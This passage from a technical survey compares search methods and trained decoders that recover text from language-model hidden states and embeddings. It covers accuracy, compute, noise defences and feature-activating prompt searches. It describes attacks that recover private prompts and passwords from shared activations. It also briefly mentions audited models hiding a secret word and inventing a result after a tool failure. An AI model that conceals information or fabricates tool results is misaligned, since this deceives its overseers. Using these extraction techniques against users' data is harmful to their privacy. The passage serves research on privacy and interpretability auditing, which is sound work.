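Both searches produced only 32 tokens, while most of the hidden states came from much further into a document, so the searches usually couldn't have reproduced the full input. They also optimized ordinary cosine similarity, whereas the reported score subtracts the average activation from both vectors before computing the cosine. De Schamphelaere and colleagues note that the scores therefore don't show the best these searches could do.

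A text can also score high without matching the original sentence. One target vector came from a sentence about the efficiency of modules and the "productive future R&D" that studying it might reveal. A MAEM text about offshore wind power, ending in "promising future R&D", had a similarity of 0.88. That may be a good result for a researcher who wants to know what the vector represents, but someone trying to recover the original sentence would get the wrong technology.

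## Compute per target and the cost of training

Counting passes through a model is one way to compare the compute that search and trained decoders use. A forward pass computes the activations for a text, and a backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse to compute gradients. When the weights are fixed and only the input changes, the two passes take about the same amount of arithmetic.

### Counting the passes

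Dong and colleagues' searches run for 50,000 steps by default. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass over the whole text, so searching for one target takes the equivalent of 100,000 forward passes through every layer up to the one the target comes from.

Each SIPIT trial takes three passes, a forward and a backward pass for the proxy and a forward pass for the real token. If the search stores its results for the earlier tokens, each pass covers only one position. At 269 trials per token on Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT needs about 800 passes per position, less than a hundredth of Dong and colleagues' default.

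The T5 decoder reads the hidden states and generates the text once. T5-base has 220 million parameters, while the first half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 4 billion. One pass through those layers therefore takes about 18 times as much arithmetic as a complete run of the decoder, and the search makes 100,000 such passes.

Collecting the hidden states to train the decoder takes one forward pass per text, so two million prompts require as much arithmetic as 20 of Dong and colleagues' searches on prompts of the same length. One round of training on these prompts adds about three more. By this rough estimate, the decoder takes less arithmetic than their search after about 23 targets, and less than SIPIT after about 2,900.

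### How the work grows

| Change | SIPIT | Search over all positions at once | Trained decoder, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger original model | More work per trial | More work per step | Little change |
| Deeper layer | More layers per trial | More layers per step | No change |
| Longer text | More positions to solve in order | More work per step | More tokens to read or write |
| Larger vocabulary | More trials | A larger lookup at the end | No change |

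Dong and colleagues found that their search took 7 times as long on a 70B model as on a 7B one and used 10 times as much memory. The backward pass adds to memory use because the GPU has to keep the intermediate results of every layer. A decoder can run without loading the original model, but collecting the decoder's training data takes more compute when that model is larger.

Long texts make searching over all positions slow. For the 4,112-token medical prompt, 50,000 steps would take about 3 × 10^18 operations, or more than seven hours on an A100 GPU sustaining 120 trillion operations per second. Stopping early could save much of this time, since progress on short prompts ended after 20,000 to 30,000 steps.

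Running time depends on how much of the work must be done in sequence, as well as on the amount of arithmetic. A search over all positions updates every token at once, but each step depends on the one before. SIPIT must finish one position before starting the next, and its gradient steps within a position are also sequential. At 269 trials per token, SIPIT needs about 50,000 sequential trials for a text of 186 tokens. For longer texts, the search over all positions needs fewer sequential steps than SIPIT, though it does more arithmetic. T5 can read all the hidden states at once but writes its output one token at a time.

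The times Nikolaou and colleagues report suggest SIPIT leaves most of the GPU idle. A ten-token Llama prompt took 549 seconds and about 2,700 trials, or 0.2 seconds per trial. At the speed assumed above, the arithmetic in one trial would take less than a millisecond. Processing one token at a time is inefficient, and converting the 4-bit weights may have added time.

Running several searches in parallel on one GPU, or testing several candidate tokens together, could bring the time per target well below the published figures. Decoders can also process targets in batches.

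### What it costs to train a decoder

Training costs range from a few GPU-hours to several hundred. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, measured the compute needed for vec2text, Morris and colleagues' method for recovering text from embeddings. Vec2text has two networks, an inverter that writes a first guess and a corrector that revises it. Elaasar and Lopes trained a pair for each of three embedding models, using 8.8 million web passages. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead trains a decoder for the features that a sparse autoencoder finds when it breaks activations into many separate directions.

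| Decoder | GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SAEVerbalizer, 27B version | 4 A100 | 8 |
| Rep2Text, adapter only | 2 A100 | 14 |
| Rep2Text, adapter and language model | 2 A100 | 38 |
| Vec2text for GTR-base | 5 RTX 6000 Ada | 160 |
| Vec2text for Mistral's mistral-embed | 5 RTX 6000 Ada | 305 |
| Vec2text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 5 RTX 6000 Ada | 308 |
| Natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B | 16 H100 | 576, plus the warm start |

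These totals are the reported hours multiplied by the number of GPUs. They are not exactly comparable, since an H100 does more work in an hour than an A100.

The corrector accounts for nearly four-fifths of vec2text's training time. It trains on the inverter's guesses, which took up 192 GB of disk for OpenAI's model. The inverter for GTR-base, which ran locally, processed 1,206 passages per second, compared with 372 for OpenAI's model and 324 for Mistral's. Since all three inverters use T5-base, the difference probably comes mostly from waiting for the companies' servers, though Elaasar and Lopes did not measure this separately. They also give no verified figure for what they spent on the embedding services.

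Decoding with vec2text also takes time, because the corrector embeds each new guess and revises it up to five times. A batch of 800 short texts took between 25 minutes and an hour on one GPU, or 1.9 to 4.5 seconds per text.

Saving the activations to disk can reduce training compute, because the original model then doesn't take up GPU memory while the decoder trains. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter decoder and compared it with using a 12-billion-parameter model to decode its own activations. With the smaller decoder, one pass through the training data took 2.7 GPU-hours instead of 7.1 in the first stage, which teaches the decoder to reconstruct text, and 11.6 instead of 26.5 in the second, which teaches it to answer questions.

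The same researchers also reused a decoder fine-tuned on Llama activations, training only a new adapter for Qwen3-4B. Its answers scored 0.260 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.254 when they trained both the decoder and the adapter for Qwen. The decoder, which takes more compute to train than the adapter, can therefore serve several original models, but each combination of model and layer still needs its own adapter.

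Reinforcement learning for natural language autoencoders takes a lot of compute because the verbalizer has to write several descriptions of each activation. On Gemma-3-27B, this stage took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half and raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. They found that this fraction grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor.

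More training may not make the descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested autoencoders for Qwen3-8B at several points in training. Scores on every test rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 iterations. After that, some kept rising, but others, such as the score for identifying a book's historical period, declined even though reconstruction kept improving. Someone interested in the tests that peak early could stop there and save most of the training compute.

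### Reading long transcripts

An autoencoder also takes a lot of compute to run. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript produces about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and production audits often involve longer transcripts.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging the activations of up to 256 neighbouring tokens and describing each average. With 256 tokens per average, a 10,000-token transcript needs 40 descriptions, or about 20,000 tokens of output.

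Averaging loses more or less information depending on how widely that information is spread. In one test, the original model had learned to keep a word secret, and the descriptions revealed it mostly at the start of the model's reply. Recovery fell steadily as the averages grew wider. In another test, the model invented a result after a tool failed, and signs of the invention appeared throughout the false passage. Widening the averages caught more of these cases until the averages extended beyond the passage.

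### The break-even number of targets

If each search costs c_search and each run of the decoder costs c_decode, the number of targets at which the savings repay the training cost, C_train, is

N = C_train / (c_search − c_decode)

Suppose, for illustration, that a decoder takes 48 GPU-hours (172,800 GPU-seconds) to train and 0.5 seconds to decode each target. For search, the example uses SIPIT's average times on one A100, which are about 28 seconds for 20 tokens on GPT-2 Small and about 550 seconds for 10 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B. It also assumes that both methods are equally accurate, use the same type of GPU and process one target at a time.

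N is 172,800 / 27.5, or about 6,300 targets, with 28-second searches, and about 310 with 550-second searches. The next table repeats the calculation with the training compute for Rep2Text's adapter and for vec2text on GTR-base. Those decoders work on single vectors, which SIPIT can't invert, so the table shows only how much training compute affects N.

| Training cost | Break-even with 28-second searches | Break-even with 550-second searches |
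|---|---|---|
| 14 GPU-hours | 1,800 | 90 |
| 48 GPU-hours | 6,300 | 310 |
| 160 GPU-hours | 21,000 | 1,050 |

The break-even point depends even more on the search algorithm. In Słowikowski and Majewski's comparison, SIPIT took about 6.5 seconds per prompt and their own most accurate search took 306 seconds. A decoder that took 48 GPU-hours to train on the same type of GPU would break even after about 28,800 targets against SIPIT and 570 against their method.

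### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts training once, but a new model or layer requires more training. Training Rep2Text adapters for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B at a single length would take about 450 GPU-hours, while a search can switch layers without any training. The break-even number therefore applies to each layer separately. For example, 100,000 targets spread evenly over 32 layers come to 3,125 per layer, which is below the break-even number of 6,300 in the first example.

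If a suitable decoder has already been published, C_train is zero for the user, and the decoder takes less compute than search from the first target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, released autoencoders for several open models.

Failed searches raise the average compute per target because they often run to the step limit. In Słowikowski and Majewski's tests, the time per token fell into two clusters, one for tokens that converged early and one for those that used every step. The correct token typically ranked near the top of the list well before step 300 in successful searches, but typically never got close to the top in failed ones.

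If 80 percent of searches succeed in 28 seconds and the rest fail after 280, the average is 78 seconds and the break-even number falls from 6,300 to about 2,200. A shorter time limit would save time but also end some searches that would have succeeded. Even for SIPIT, which recovered every prompt, running time on GPT-2 averaged 28 seconds with a standard deviation of 36.

The formula also treats a wrong answer as equal to a right one. If only exact recoveries count, we can compare the cost of each exact recovery instead. Let p be the share of texts that the search recovers exactly and a the share that the decoder does. The break-even number becomes

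N = C_train / ((a/p) × c_search − c_decode)

If every 28-second search succeeds and the decoder recovers 61.4 percent of texts, as Dong and colleagues' decoder did on short prompts, the break-even number of targets rises from 6,300 to about 10,400. If the decoder recovers less than about 1.8 percent, the denominator is negative, and the search takes less compute per exact recovery for any number of targets. This would apply to the prompts averaging 177 tokens, none of which their decoder recovered exactly. But its token F1 on them was still 73, which may be enough for someone who only needs to know what a text is about.

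## Unfamiliar text, altered models and noise

Even when a target comes from real text, the text may be of a new kind, someone may have modified the model, or the vector may contain noise. For a trained decoder, all three are distribution shifts, because its training pairs came from particular texts, a particular model and usually clean activations. A search has no training data, but it relies on the right text reproducing the target exactly when run through its copy of the model. This holds for new kinds of text but not for a modified model or a noisy vector.

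### Decoders and searches on new kinds of text

Dong and colleagues trained their T5 decoder on the general instructions in NoRobots and tested it on long questions to counsellors and long programming problems. With Llama-3.3-70B as the original model, the decoder's best token F1 was 90.8 on the counselling questions, with a BLEU of 79, but only 60.4 on the programming problems, with a BLEU of 21. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the decoder produced no meaningful text for the programming problems, and more training on the same instructions didn't fix this.

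In one failure, the prompt contained a database table and the decoder's output was full of markers for unknown characters. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a lack of similar code in the training text. But such markers normally stand for characters missing from a tokenizer's vocabulary, so T5's vocabulary may be part of the cause, and more training text would not add the missing characters to it.

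The search methods make no assumption about the subject of a text, but code can still be harder for them. With identical settings on Llama-3-8B, Token Basis Selection had a token F1 of 90.6 on the counselling questions and 76.2 on the programming problems. Better settings raised both scores above 90. The additional errors were mostly in the English descriptions of the problems, not in the code. Since this search uses no training text, distribution shift can't explain the difference, and it may not explain all of the decoder's difficulty with code either.

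Elaasar and Lopes found a similar ranking for text embeddings. They trained vec2text on web passages and tested it on five kinds of text, with 800 examples of each, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the percentage of texts it recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Text | GTR-base | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
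| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

Many of the health-related instructions may follow familiar patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which would make them easier to guess. Exact match fell for all three embedding models when a language model paraphrased the general instructions, so familiar wording may matter as well as a familiar topic.

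None of the five kinds of text comes from the web passages used in training, and Elaasar and Lopes didn't test on new passages from that collection. So their results show which texts are harder to recover, but not how much accuracy vec2text loses on unfamiliar text. They also didn't test with mismatched embeddings, so we don't know how much of each score comes from the decoder's prior.

### Unfamiliar lengths and passwords

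In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), Seputis, Li and colleagues reran vec2text with its published weights. The table compares their token F1 scores with those of Morris and colleagues. The decoder was trained on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages.

| Collection | Average tokens | Original F1 | Rerun F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Signal1M tweets | 24 | 92.5 | 80.1 |
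| MS MARCO | 72 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Climate-Fever | 73 | 82.6 | 80.5 |
| Natural Questions | 95 | 72.7 | 53.0 |
| BioASQ biomedical articles | 127 | 59.5 | 42.7 |
| TREC-News | 128 | 51.5 | 36.4 |

Seputis and colleagues suspect that their lower scores come from different versions of the decoder and the small samples in the original tests, some with only 90 texts. In both sets of results, F1 on Climate-Fever is within five points of F1 on MS MARCO. The two collections have texts of about the same length, so the change of subject seems to have had little effect on F1. The much lower scores at the bottom of the table could come from the longer texts, the new subjects or both.

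A decoder can be less accurate on text of an unfamiliar length, even when the subject is familiar. The same decoder, trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, exactly recovered only 4.8 percent of MS MARCO passages cut to 32 tokens. A separate decoder that Morris and colleagues trained for that length recovered 60.9 percent. Yet the 128-token decoder did almost perfectly on the Quora questions, which are even shorter. The questions are complete texts, while many of the shortened passages presumably stop mid-sentence, so the abrupt endings may have caused some of the errors.

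Seputis and colleagues also tested 1,000 passwords at each of three strengths. The decoder recovered 36 percent of the easy ones (such as "mafia4"), 22 percent of the medium ones and 4 percent of the hard ones, which include random-looking strings of letters and digits. The hard passwords are less predictable, but they are also longer, averaging 11.2 tokens compared with 3.5 for the easy ones. A second published decoder, trained for a different embedding model, recovered no passwords.

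Searches have done much better on random strings. SIPIT recovered all the ones it was tested on, and SODA recovered 79.5 percent of strings of up to ten tokens. These searches worked from hidden states and logits, so their results aren't directly comparable with results from embeddings, but they show that a search can recover text that no language model would predict.

### Searching with the wrong weights

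Companies often fine-tune a public model and keep the new weights private. An attacker who sees hidden states from the private version can try searching with the public one. Dong and colleagues first trained a copy of Llama-3 to imitate the private model's hidden states on general instructions, then ran Token Basis Selection on this copy. The table shows token F1 for two target models, Llama-3.1 and a version of Llama-3 fine-tuned on medical instructions.

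| Target model | Text | Search with original Llama-3 | Search with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Llama-3 | Counselling questions | 32.1 | 43.4 |
| Medical Llama-3 | Programming problems | 18.6 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1 | Counselling questions | 27.5 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.1 | Programming problems | 15.6 | 16.7 |

Comparable searches on Llama-3 with the exact weights scored 90.6 and 76.2, so even the best substitute lost more than half of the accuracy. Tuning the search to the wrong model lowered accuracy further. The basis that had improved accuracy with the exact weights reduced F1 from 32.1 to 14.8 when the search used the original Llama-3 to recover text from the medical version's activations.

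The T5 decoder scored much higher. Dong and colleagues trained it on hidden states from Llama-3.1 and applied it unchanged to Llama-3, where its token F1 was 78.6 on the counselling questions and 40.6 on the programming problems. The search scored 30.8 and 16.7 in the closest comparison, which went in the opposite direction, from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1. The decoder's low score on the programming problems is probably due more to the unfamiliar text than to the change of model, because it also scored poorly on them when the model was the same.

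The search does badly because it tries to match the target as closely as possible. Let h be the substitute model and h′ the model that produced the target. The true text x then has a residual of

‖h(x) − h′(x)‖

which is usually greater than zero. Token Basis Selection adjusts continuous vectors, so it can reduce this residual by moving them away from the true tokens' embeddings to compensate for the difference between the models. The nearest tokens may then be wrong even though the match is good. The decoder doesn't try to reproduce the target, and a small change in the hidden states may leave its most probable text unchanged.

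A search that tests real tokens can't compensate in this way. But in the *LLM-Attack Suite* experiment on fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, SIPIT with the public weights still recovered more tokens than a decoder trained on the public model, so a modified model is not always a reason to prefer a decoder. However, fine-tuning may have changed GPT-2's hidden states less than Meta's further training changed Llama-3's.

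### Describing activations from fine-tuned copies

An auditor may also want to use a published verbalizer on a fine-tuned model without training a new one. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, using 12 models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. They made these models by fine-tuning copies of four base models, with "moon", "ship" or "snow" as the secret. The verbalizers had been trained only on activations from the original models.

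The descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of token positions. To check that the verbalizers weren't just finding the word in the text, Torrielli and colleagues looked at four prompts that asked for the secret but contained none of the three words. At positions where the text was identical for all three copies of a base model, the descriptions named the right word 12 to 25 percent of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8 percent of the time. The difference must come from the activations, since the text and verbalizer were the same.

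This is better evidence than the earlier test with the fictitious study of AI training, because the verbalizer's weights had never held the secret. In the earlier test, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model that had learned about the study. The verbalizer's descriptions still got the context wrong here. For one prompt that only asked for the secret word, they described a trivia quiz or word puzzle about the moon, ships or snow, depending on the copy.

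The test also covered only copies that differed from their base models by a small set of added weights, and the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor who didn't know the word would have to notice that it kept recurring. Torrielli and colleagues didn't train verbalizers for the fine-tuned copies, so we can't tell how much the change of model reduced the number of mentions.

### Noise in the target

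Someone who has to share hidden states may add noise to protect the text. Dong and colleagues tested several such defences against their decoder, using counselling questions and the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. They also measured how much each defence lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25 percent.

- Running the model with 4-bit weights changed the decoder's token F1 only from 88.8 to 88.6.
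- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the input embeddings pushed the MMLU score below 40 percent but hardly affected recovery. Noise of 0.05 did prevent recovery, but it also reduced the model to guessing.
- Setting at least 70 percent of the hidden states' coordinates to zero also reduced the model to guessing, while the recovered texts kept an embedding similarity above 0.70 to the originals.
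- Random noise added directly to the hidden states had little effect on recovery at a level that slightly harmed the model's answers.

The third result is weaker than it sounds. In the experiments with substitute models, a similarity of 0.72 went with a token F1 of only 43, so these texts may have had many wrong words. But the other tests show that the decoder tolerates a fair amount of noise.

Token Basis Selection, by contrast, recovered nothing meaningful even at the lowest level of noise Dong and colleagues added to the hidden states. They report this in one sentence, without scores. *DeepInvert* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about both of their searches and finds that trained nonlinear decoders are more robust. It also shows that the same noise can affect one model more than another. Under one defence, the average coordinate was 6.5 times as large as the noise in Llama-3-8B but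 only 1.5 times as large in Qwen3.5-27B, and recovery was worse for Qwen.

Vec2text is less robust. When Seputis and colleagues rounded embeddings to 8 bits, its BLEU fell from 59 to 19 on one collection and from 36 to 27 on another, while search engines using the rounded embeddings worked about as well as before. A suitable amount of Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Vec2text is probably more sensitive than Dong and colleagues' decoder partly because it works from a single embedding, whereas their decoder has a hidden state for every token and so has more evidence. Vec2text also improves its first guess by using small differences between embeddings, which noise can hide. Retraining it on rounded embeddings might recover some of the lost accuracy.

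### Why noise misleads a continuous search

The Jacobian J, which describes how small changes to the input vectors affect the hidden states, helps explain the failure of Token Basis Selection. Suppose the true embeddings are w, the search finds ŵ and the noise is e. For small changes, the search matches the noisy target exactly when

J(ŵ − w) = e

If the model's layers shrink embedding changes in some direction to a hundredth of their length, the search has to move the embeddings by 10 to match noise of length 0.1 in the corresponding direction of the hidden states. The search can therefore fit the noise almost perfectly and end up with embeddings nearest to the wrong tokens. Running more steps may only fit the noise more closely.

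A decoder chooses among texts, so noise causes an error only if it makes a wrong token more probable than the right one. When the evidence becomes too weak, the decoder relies on its prior, so it tends to return fluent text with wrong details, whereas a continuous search tends to return stray tokens.

### Why SIPIT succeeds on quantized models

SIPIT's perfect recovery on quantized models is consistent with the failure of Token Basis Selection, because SIPIT appears to have run its candidates through the same quantized model, so the target contained no unexplained noise. In a separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, Nikolaou and colleagues also found that quantization didn't push the states of different prompts closer together. The smallest distance between final-layer states was 1.27 at full precision and 2.28 with 4-bit weights.

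Unexplained noise would be a harder test, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave it to future work. Their half-gap rule guarantees success only for small errors, but it covers the worst case, in which the noise points straight at a wrong token. Random noise rarely does. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s in each coordinate, and a wrong token's state is a distance D from the true one. The wrong token looks closer only if the noise extends more than D/2 in its direction, which has probability

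p = Φ(−D / 2s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If D is 4 and s is 0.4, p is about 3 in 10 million. Even if all 128,000 or so wrong tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary were at this distance, the chance of an error at one position would be under 4 percent. With 4,096 coordinates, the noise has a total length of about 25.6, far above the guaranteed limit of 2.

SIPIT's usual test would not work here. The true token has a residual of about 25.6 and a wrong one about 25.9, and the length of the noise varies by about as much as this difference, so no tolerance could reliably separate them. The search would have to try every token in the vocabulary at each position and choose the one with the nearest state, which takes nearly 500 times as many trials as SIPIT needed on Llama-3.1-8B. This calculation suggests that testing real tokens could withstand much more noise than Token Basis Selection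 does, but experiments would have to confirm it.

### When re-encoding exposes a wrong answer

A decoder's mistakes are often fluent, so it helps to check its output by running it back through the model. How useful this check is depends on whether the text, the model or the activations have changed.

| Change | Residual of the true text | How to judge a proposed text |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of text | Zero, apart from numerical error | Reject it if the residual is larger |
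| Known rounding or quantized weights | Zero, if the check uses the same rounding or weights | Reject it if the residual is larger |
| Modified model with unknown weights | The distance between the two models' states | Compare it with other texts, with caution |
| Random noise | About the length of the noise | Compare it with other texts |

The check works well for new text. Dong and colleagues note that an attacker usually doesn't have the original text and may be unable to confirm a recovery. However, with the exact model and a clean target, the residual is enough to confirm it, as Słowikowski and Majewski showed for GPT-2. If a decoder turns a programming problem into a plausible paragraph about something else, re-encoding will reveal the error. The residual should be close to numerical error, because text with a wrong name or date can still have a high cosine similarity.

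If the model has been modified, the check is reliable only when the proposed text can be run through the modified version. Running the text through the public version mixes two sources of error, and a wrong text may have a smaller residual than the true one. Testing known texts on both models would at least show how large a residual to expect.

Random noise in the target prevents even the true text from matching exactly, but search compares every proposed text with the same noisy target. A text with many wrong tokens will usually have a clearly larger residual than the true text, while one with a single wrong name may be too close to tell apart, especially if the target is one vector for a long passage.

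## Directions, differences and averages as targets

Researchers obtain directions by subtracting one average activation from another, training a linear probe, or taking them from a sparse autoencoder, and they want to know what each direction stands for. A search can look for text that activates the direction strongly, and a decoder can describe the direction in words. Unlike a noisy target, however, a direction has no source text to check either answer against.

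### Targets that no text produced

Exact match and token F1 compare a proposed text with the true one, so neither is defined for a direction, which has no true text. We can still compute a residual, but its lowest possible value is no longer zero and is unknown. A search that ends with a large residual may therefore have stopped too early or found the best text there is.

Mishra and colleagues tested their theorem about steering by running SIPIT on steered activations from three models, and found no matching prompts. When they took the nearest tokens instead, the resulting prompts didn't reproduce the steered activations or the steered responses. They also proved that even if a steering vector is chosen so that one steered state exactly matches the state of some real prompt, the two sequences almost surely differ again at the next position. These results concern exact matches and leave open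 how close a prompt can come. A close match may be enough to interpret a direction, but closeness can be measured in more than one way.

### Three objectives that pick different texts

A search can maximize the projection v · h(x), maximize the cosine similarity between v and h(x), or minimize the distance ‖h(x) − v‖. Suppose v is (1, 0) and there are three texts to choose from:

| Text | h(x) | Projection | Cosine | Distance |
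|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (6, 4) | **6** | 0.83 | 6.4 |
| b | (4, 1) | 4 | **0.97** | 3.2 |
| c | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | **1.0** |

Each objective selects a different text. Projection selects text a, whose state has the largest component along v, even though it also has a large component in another direction. Cosine selects text b, whose state has only a small component in directions other than v. Distance selects text c because its state is short, like v, even though that state is the least aligned with v.

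The result for distance depends on the length of v, which is often arbitrary. If v is s times a unit vector u, then

‖h(x) − su‖² = ‖h(x)‖² − 2s(u · h(x)) + s²

The last term is the same for every text. When s is small, the first term dominates and texts with short states rank highest. When s is large, the middle term dominates and the ranking approaches the one for projection. In the example, text b is closest if v is (4, 0), and text a is closest if v is (10, 0). Minimizing distance therefore makes sense for a complete steered activation, which has a meaningful length, but not for a direction alone.

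Hidden states also share a large common component, which cancels out when a direction comes from subtracting two averages. A search can subtract the average state μ from h(x) before comparing the result with v. This subtracts v · μ from every projection, so the ranking by projection stays the same, but the rankings by cosine and distance can change.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Text that maximizes a projection is usually gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, introduced Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which extends GCG to favour fluent text. It maximizes

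L(x) = f(x) − λ × C(x)

Here f(x) is the quantity of interest, such as a neuron's activation or a projection onto a direction. C(x) is the cross-entropy, a language model's average next-token loss on x, which is high for improbable text. The number λ sets how much fluency matters.

The best λ varies from one feature to another, so EPO tries several at once. In their experiments on Pythia-12B, Thompson and colleagues used eight values between 0.1 and 10 and ran these steps for 300 rounds:

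1. Begin with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. From each prompt, make 32 variants, each with one token replaced by one of the 512 that the gradient ranks highest for that position.
3. For each λ, keep the variant with the highest L.
4. Every 30 rounds, pick a λ at random, keep only the best prompt for it, and rebuild the population from that prompt. This helps the search escape local minima.

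The result is a set of prompts along a trade-off curve, from fluent text with a modest activation to gibberish with a high one. In one test, f was the lead of the token "dog" over the next most likely token, and prompts could not contain the word "dog". The table shows the scores of three prompts that EPO found, under different values of λ.

| Prompt | Lead of "dog" | Cross-entropy | L, λ = 0.1 | L, λ = 1 | L, λ = 10 |
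|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 0.97 | 4.51 | 0.52 | −3.54 | **−44.1** |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 5.34 | 2.71 | **−2.10** | −50.1 |
| canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The | 4.57 | 8.81 | **3.69** | −4.24 | −83.6 |

Ordinary 12-token passages have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 (standard deviation 1.1), so Thompson and colleagues count anything below 6 as ordinary text. Only the last prompt is unusual by that standard.

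"Fluent Dreaming for Language Models" studies in detail one neuron that activates on phrases such as "for example". Its method, EPO, found prompts that activate the neuron more strongly than any text in a 500-million-token sample of training data, including prompts that combine "i.e." with "example". EPO also found that the misspelling "exmaple" activates the neuron, which would be hard to discover by searching text without a large dataset. But individual runs were unreliable. Across 60 runs from different random prompts, the highest activation reached in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

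In the experiment closest to the problem here, Thompson and colleagues used 50 random directions at each of seven layers. They compared EPO with 1,024 random prompts and with a scan of 100 million tokens of training text. EPO reached the highest projections at every layer, though its projections were lower in the middle layers. When they counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better. EPO's advantage thus came from text unlike the training data. An auditor looking for unexpected triggers may want such text, but it may reveal little about what the direction does in normal use.

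Each EPO run took about 200 seconds on one GPU. A scan takes more compute at first, but one scan can serve thousands of directions, so EPO makes the most sense when there are only a few.

### Later searches for features

Recent work has mostly used features from sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder has two directions for each feature. It uses the encoder direction to measure how active the feature is in a hidden state, and it adds the decoder direction when it reconstructs the state. Searching for text that activates the feature therefore in effect maximizes the hidden state's projection onto the encoder direction.

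*ADAPT* replaces GCG's random starting prompts with prompts it builds from the model's next-token predictions, keeping those that activate the feature most. It then alternates between token swaps based on the gradient and token swaps based on the model's predictions. On 486 features from Gemma 2 2B, it reached a higher activation than GCG on 70 percent and than EPO on 79 percent. A run took about 80 seconds.

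In the same comparison, GCG beat EPO on 63 percent of features. In *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), however, EPO beat GCG on 92 percent of 205 features. The results are compatible because *ContextBench* counted only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, and most of GCG's output falls outside that range. Under the same limit, EPO also beat the strongest examples from a training corpus on 95 percent of features.

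It is less clear whether fluency helps people interpret a feature. *ADAPT* had three raters score prompts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations its prompts produced and did not noticeably improve their ratings. Prompts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.65). However, the raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and its strongest dataset examples, so they were judging whether a prompt showed a known pattern, which is easier than discovering the pattern from the prompt.

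Search can also correct a misleading label. Graham and colleagues describe a feature that activated only weakly on text GPT-4o wrote from the feature's published description. EPO's prompts showed that the feature activates mostly on the number 1. For another feature, the dataset examples mostly suggested recent celebrities, but EPO found prompts with higher activations that named famous people from the past.

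### Giving a direction to a decoder

The hidden states used to train a decoder have similar lengths and share a common component. A direction may have any length and lack that component, so it lies outside the training data even if it represents a familiar concept. One solution is to train the decoder on directions.

*SAEVerbalizer* does this with the decoder directions of sparse-autoencoder features. It runs a language model on a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation, and at one layer it changes the hidden states of several prompt tokens:

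h′ = h + α × n × v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length removes differences in length between features. The number n is the average length of the hidden states being changed, and α sets the length of the added vector relative to n. If n is 200 and α is 0.2, the added vector has length 40. Because the direction is added to ordinary hidden states, the sum keeps their common component. The researchers then train the layers after the injection to write the feature's explanation.

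The training explanations come from Neuronpedia, a public database in which language models describe features based on the texts that activate them most. A language model judged whether the explanations for new features agreed with Neuronpedia's. The table shows the share that agreed after training on 12,000 features.

| Model | Earliest layer tested | Latest layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 19.6% | 3.9% |
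| Gemma-3-4B | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.1% | 24.5% |

Larger models did better, and so did earlier injection, perhaps because it leaves more layers to process the direction. But each entry uses a different autoencoder, and some autoencoders' features may be harder to explain. For the best configuration, agreement was 1.6 percent without training, 36 percent with 1,500 examples and 52 percent with 48,000. It was 80.5 percent on a smaller set of features that had clearer explanations and came early in the autoencoder's list, where its training concentrates the most important features. Agreement stayed between 50 and 54 percent for strengths α from 0.1 to 1, but fell to 19 percent at 0.01.

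Agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't establish that an explanation is right. For example, one feature activates most on the word "forever" in many different contexts. Neuronpedia describes it as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the decoder wrote "forever", which fits the evidence better. *SAEVerbalizer*'s main argument for its method is that reading a feature's direction avoids superficial explanations based on activating texts. Training the decoder on such explanations from Neuronpedia weakens that argument.

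The decoder can combine directions. When the researchers injected a feature for love and enthusiasm together with one for coffee, it wrote "love of coffee". Reversing a direction gave less intelligible results, such as "lesson plan" for the reverse of "lessons learned". A sparse autoencoder never activates a feature negatively, so there are no activating texts to compare with a description of the reversed direction.

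### Differences between two models

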